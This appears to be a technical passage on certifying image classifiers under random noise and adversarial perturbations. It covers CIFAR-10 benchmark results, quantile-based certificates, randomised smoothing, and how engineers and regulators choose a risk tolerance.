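The experiments in *PRBench* show how much changing the noise can affect trained networks. The table gives the probability that a network still classifies a CIFAR-10 image correctly after noise is added, averaged over the images it classifies correctly without noise. The noise radius is 0.03 in the first column of results and 0.12 in the second.

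| Training method | Uniform noise, 0.03 | Uniform noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform random noise | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Tail average | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial, standard | 99.63% | 94.85% |

At the smaller radius, the four networks are within two percentage points of each other, so a test at that radius alone would have shown little of the difference that appears at the larger one. The type of noise also matters. With Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than normal noise, the network trained on uniform noise fell to 48.09 per cent at 0.12, while the adversarially trained one stayed at 91.29 per cent.

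The tail average also limits the effect of some changes. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes it as the expected value under a worst-case perturbed distribution. For the margin, T(ε) is the lowest mean that can result when no event becomes more than 1/ε times as likely. At ε = 0.05, the worst such change makes every failure of the mild network 20 times as likely. It then fails 80 per cent of the time, and its mean margin is

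0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 3 = 0.52,

which is its tail average. The positive mean doesn't prevent the network from failing most of the time, so this guarantee suits applications in which good and bad margins really do offset each other.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, set a quantile threshold on clean images and then applied it to corrupted ones. They used six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and a little noise. For each of 1,000 calibration images, they measured the largest distance that any of these changes moved the vector of class scores, and multiplied it by √2. If the image's margin, the gap between its two highest scores, is larger than this number, none of the six changes can alter the prediction. They used a high quantile of these 1,000 numbers, rather than of the margins, as the threshold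 and certified every new image whose margin was larger.

A chosen number β is the upper limit on the probability that an image receives a certificate and one of the changes still alters its prediction, provided that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. At β = 0.05, the method certified 23.2 per cent of clean images on average over 84 runs, and at most 0.3 per cent of images in any run had a false certificate. The same kind of threshold certified 0.02 to 0.8 per cent of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.1 to 3.3 per cent of clean images in the same runs. None of the certified predictions changed.

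This is weak evidence that the guarantee holds on corrupted images. The smallest β in the experiment was 0.01, and at most 0.8 per cent of the corrupted images had a certificate, so the share of false certificates would have stayed below β even if every certified prediction had changed. The experiment does show that the method becomes almost useless on these images, because it certifies so few of them.

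### When an attacker chooses the input

A change in the weather doesn't seek out a network's weak points, but an attacker does. The simplest case is a linear margin with normal noise,

Z = m + wᵀδ,

where m is the margin at the clean image, w is a fixed list of weights and δ is the noise. The image has 784 pixels, and the noise on each is independent with standard deviation σ. The margin has standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the failure probability is Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)). For this to be 0.001, m/‖w‖ must be 3.09σ, which is the distance from the clean image to the nearest unsafe input.

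A typical noise pattern is much longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of 784 squares with mean σ², so its length is about σ√784 = 28σ. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving the image slightly more than 3.09σ straight towards it, about a ninth of the typical noise length. Random noise rarely pushes the image across because nearly all of its length lies in directions that leave the margin unchanged. Its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ.

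The attack can be hard to see. If all the weights have the same absolute value, the attacker changes each pixel by 0.11σ. With σ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the change is 0.011, or less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image.

A stricter tolerance hardly helps. At a failure probability of one in a billion, the boundary is 6σ away, about a fifth of the typical noise length. For the boundary to be as far away as the typical noise length, 28σ, the failure probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁷², which is too small to establish by random testing. The distance to the boundary also shrinks relative to the noise length as the number of inputs grows. For a colour image with 224 × 224 pixels and a failure probability of 0.001, an attacker needs a change of less than 1 per cent of the typical noise length.

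For a nonlinear network, the certificate gives no minimum distance from the clean image to an unsafe input, because a tiny unsafe region right next to the clean image can have a probability far below 0.001. If the network instead fails only on unusually long noise patterns, the nearest unsafe input is about 30σ away. For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds whatever the shape of the unsafe region. If the failure probability is 0.001, at least half of all noisy images lie within 3.09σ of an unsafe input.

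An attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights. If the failure probability is 0.001, anyone who can submit images and see the results can add random noise until one fails, which takes a thousand attempts on average. The network is a fixed function, so the attacker can save that input and it will fail every time.

A high score for the predicted class does not rule out an attack. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The attacks made the networks so confident in the wrong class that a random clean image got a higher confidence score than a random attacked one only about 2 per cent of the time. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same under six mild changes to the image detected the attacks much better, until the attacker also optimised for stability. When the attacker put the most weight on stability, the check did worse than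 guessing, but only 9 per cent of the attacks still changed the prediction. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim adversarial robustness.

### Whether random and adversarial robustness are separate problems

Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random noise and attacks require different methods, and the linear example supports them. Requiring safety against every change up to the typical noise length would rule out a network that random noise causes to fail only one time in a billion. But an attacker can make the same network fail with a change a fifth of that length. The gap that Weng and colleagues measured between probabilistic and worst-case radii also supports the distinction, though loose bounds made their gap smaller than the real one.

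A theoretical result of Robey and colleagues also supports the separation. They study linear classifiers for two classes of normally distributed data, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. Requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of the noise lowers accuracy compared with the best classifier for clean data, but this loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, while the loss from requiring robustness to every point of the ball doesn't shrink. The geometry is the same as in the linear example. In 784 dimensions, only 0.1 per cent of the ball lies more than about a ninth of its radius from the centre in any one direction, so a classifier that may ignore this part loses very little accuracy.

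*PRBench* gives evidence on the other side, at least for training. All six adversarial training methods in it also raised the probability of a correct prediction under random noise, whereas training on random noise gave almost no protection against strong attacks. It cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at random noise. The linear example shows why training against attacks also helps against random noise. Moving the boundary from 3.09σ to 6σ to stop an attacker also lowers the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion. But this argument leaves out errors on clean images, which adversarial training usually increases, so the methods' ranking depends heavily on whether one counts all images.

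The two positions are compatible if one separates training from certification. Adversarial training may well be a good way to produce a network that tolerates noise, even if the two settings require different certification methods.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise probabilities to certify a classifier against attackers, but the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. Given a network f, the smoothed classifier g adds normal noise to an image many times and returns the class that f predicts most often. Formally, g(x) is the most probable value of f(x + δ), where δ is normal noise, independent across pixels, with standard deviation σ.

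Suppose f predicts class A with probability p when the noise is centred on the clean image, and an attacker then shifts the image by a vector of length t. For a given p, the shift lowers the probability of A most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to distinguish two distributions.) For any f, the probability of A after the shift is therefore at least

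Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

If this is above one half, A is still the most probable class, so g keeps its prediction for every shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.999 this radius is 3.09σ, the same as in the linear example, whose flat boundary is the worst case.

The same test supports two different certificates. Suppose an engineer runs f on 11,508 noisy copies of an image and gets class A every time. Then, with confidence 0.99999, p is at least 0.999, so f predicts A on at least 99.9 per cent of noisy copies and g predicts A for every change shorter than 3.09σ. The certificate for f applies to random noise with a typical length of 28σ but gives no guarantee against an attacker, while the one for g holds for any change an attacker chooses within 3.09σ, about a ninth of the typical noise length.

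The difference is clearest for a network f with a tiny pocket of errors around the clean image. The network misclassifies the image, but the smoothed classifier g returns the right class because noisy copies of the image almost never land in the pocket. The guarantee for g doesn't apply to f, so the engineer has to deploy g and run f many times for each input. Kalita and Singh point out that the method requires changing the classifier. It also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

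The formula does say something about f itself if the noise arrives after the attack. For example, an attacker may put a sticker on a road sign before a camera photographs it and adds its own noise. If f has a failure probability of at most ε under normal noise around the original image, its failure probability after a shift of length t is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + t/σ).

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.018 for a shift of length σ and 0.14 for a shift of 2σ. The total variation bound is weaker, at 0.38 for a shift of σ, because it doesn't use the fact that both distributions are normal. These bounds help only against small shifts, and only if the attacker can't control the noise added afterward.

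### Who chooses the tolerance

The tolerance ε depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, so it cannot be calculated from the network. Anderson and Sojoudi cite a guide on safety aspects from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), according to which absolute safety never exists and the goal is tolerable risk. Whoever answers for the consequences, such as the operator or a regulator, should decide what risk is tolerable. The people a failure would harm should also be heard, since they may not benefit from the system.

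An engineer can translate that decision into a tolerance. Suppose a regulator accepts an average of one harmful event in ten years. The system receives 1,000 inputs a day, or 3.65 million in ten years, and a backup prevents harm in 99 per cent of failures. The system may therefore fail 100 times on average, which gives a tolerance of 100/3,650,000, or about 0.000027. If conditions in service could make failures up to twice as likely as in the test, the engineer must halve the tolerance, to about 0.000014. Certifying the network at this tolerance with confidence 0.99999 takes about 840,000 draws.

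The backup's assumed success rate also depends on how severe the errors are. A backup that corrects an error of ten centimetres may not correct one of a hundred metres, so the mild and severe networks shouldn't have the same tolerance. Separate limits for different margins can account for this, for example a failure probability of 0.01 overall and one in a million for a margin below −10. Each limit sets a minimum for the level at its own tolerance: r̄(0.01) ≥ 0 and r̄(0.000001) ≥ −10.

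The tolerance in a training method is chosen to produce a good network. Robey and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performed best on held-out data. That value may not be an acceptable level of risk. A network trained with a tolerance of 0.1 might still have to meet a tolerance of 0.001 in service, and the only way to find out whether it does is to test it at 0.001.
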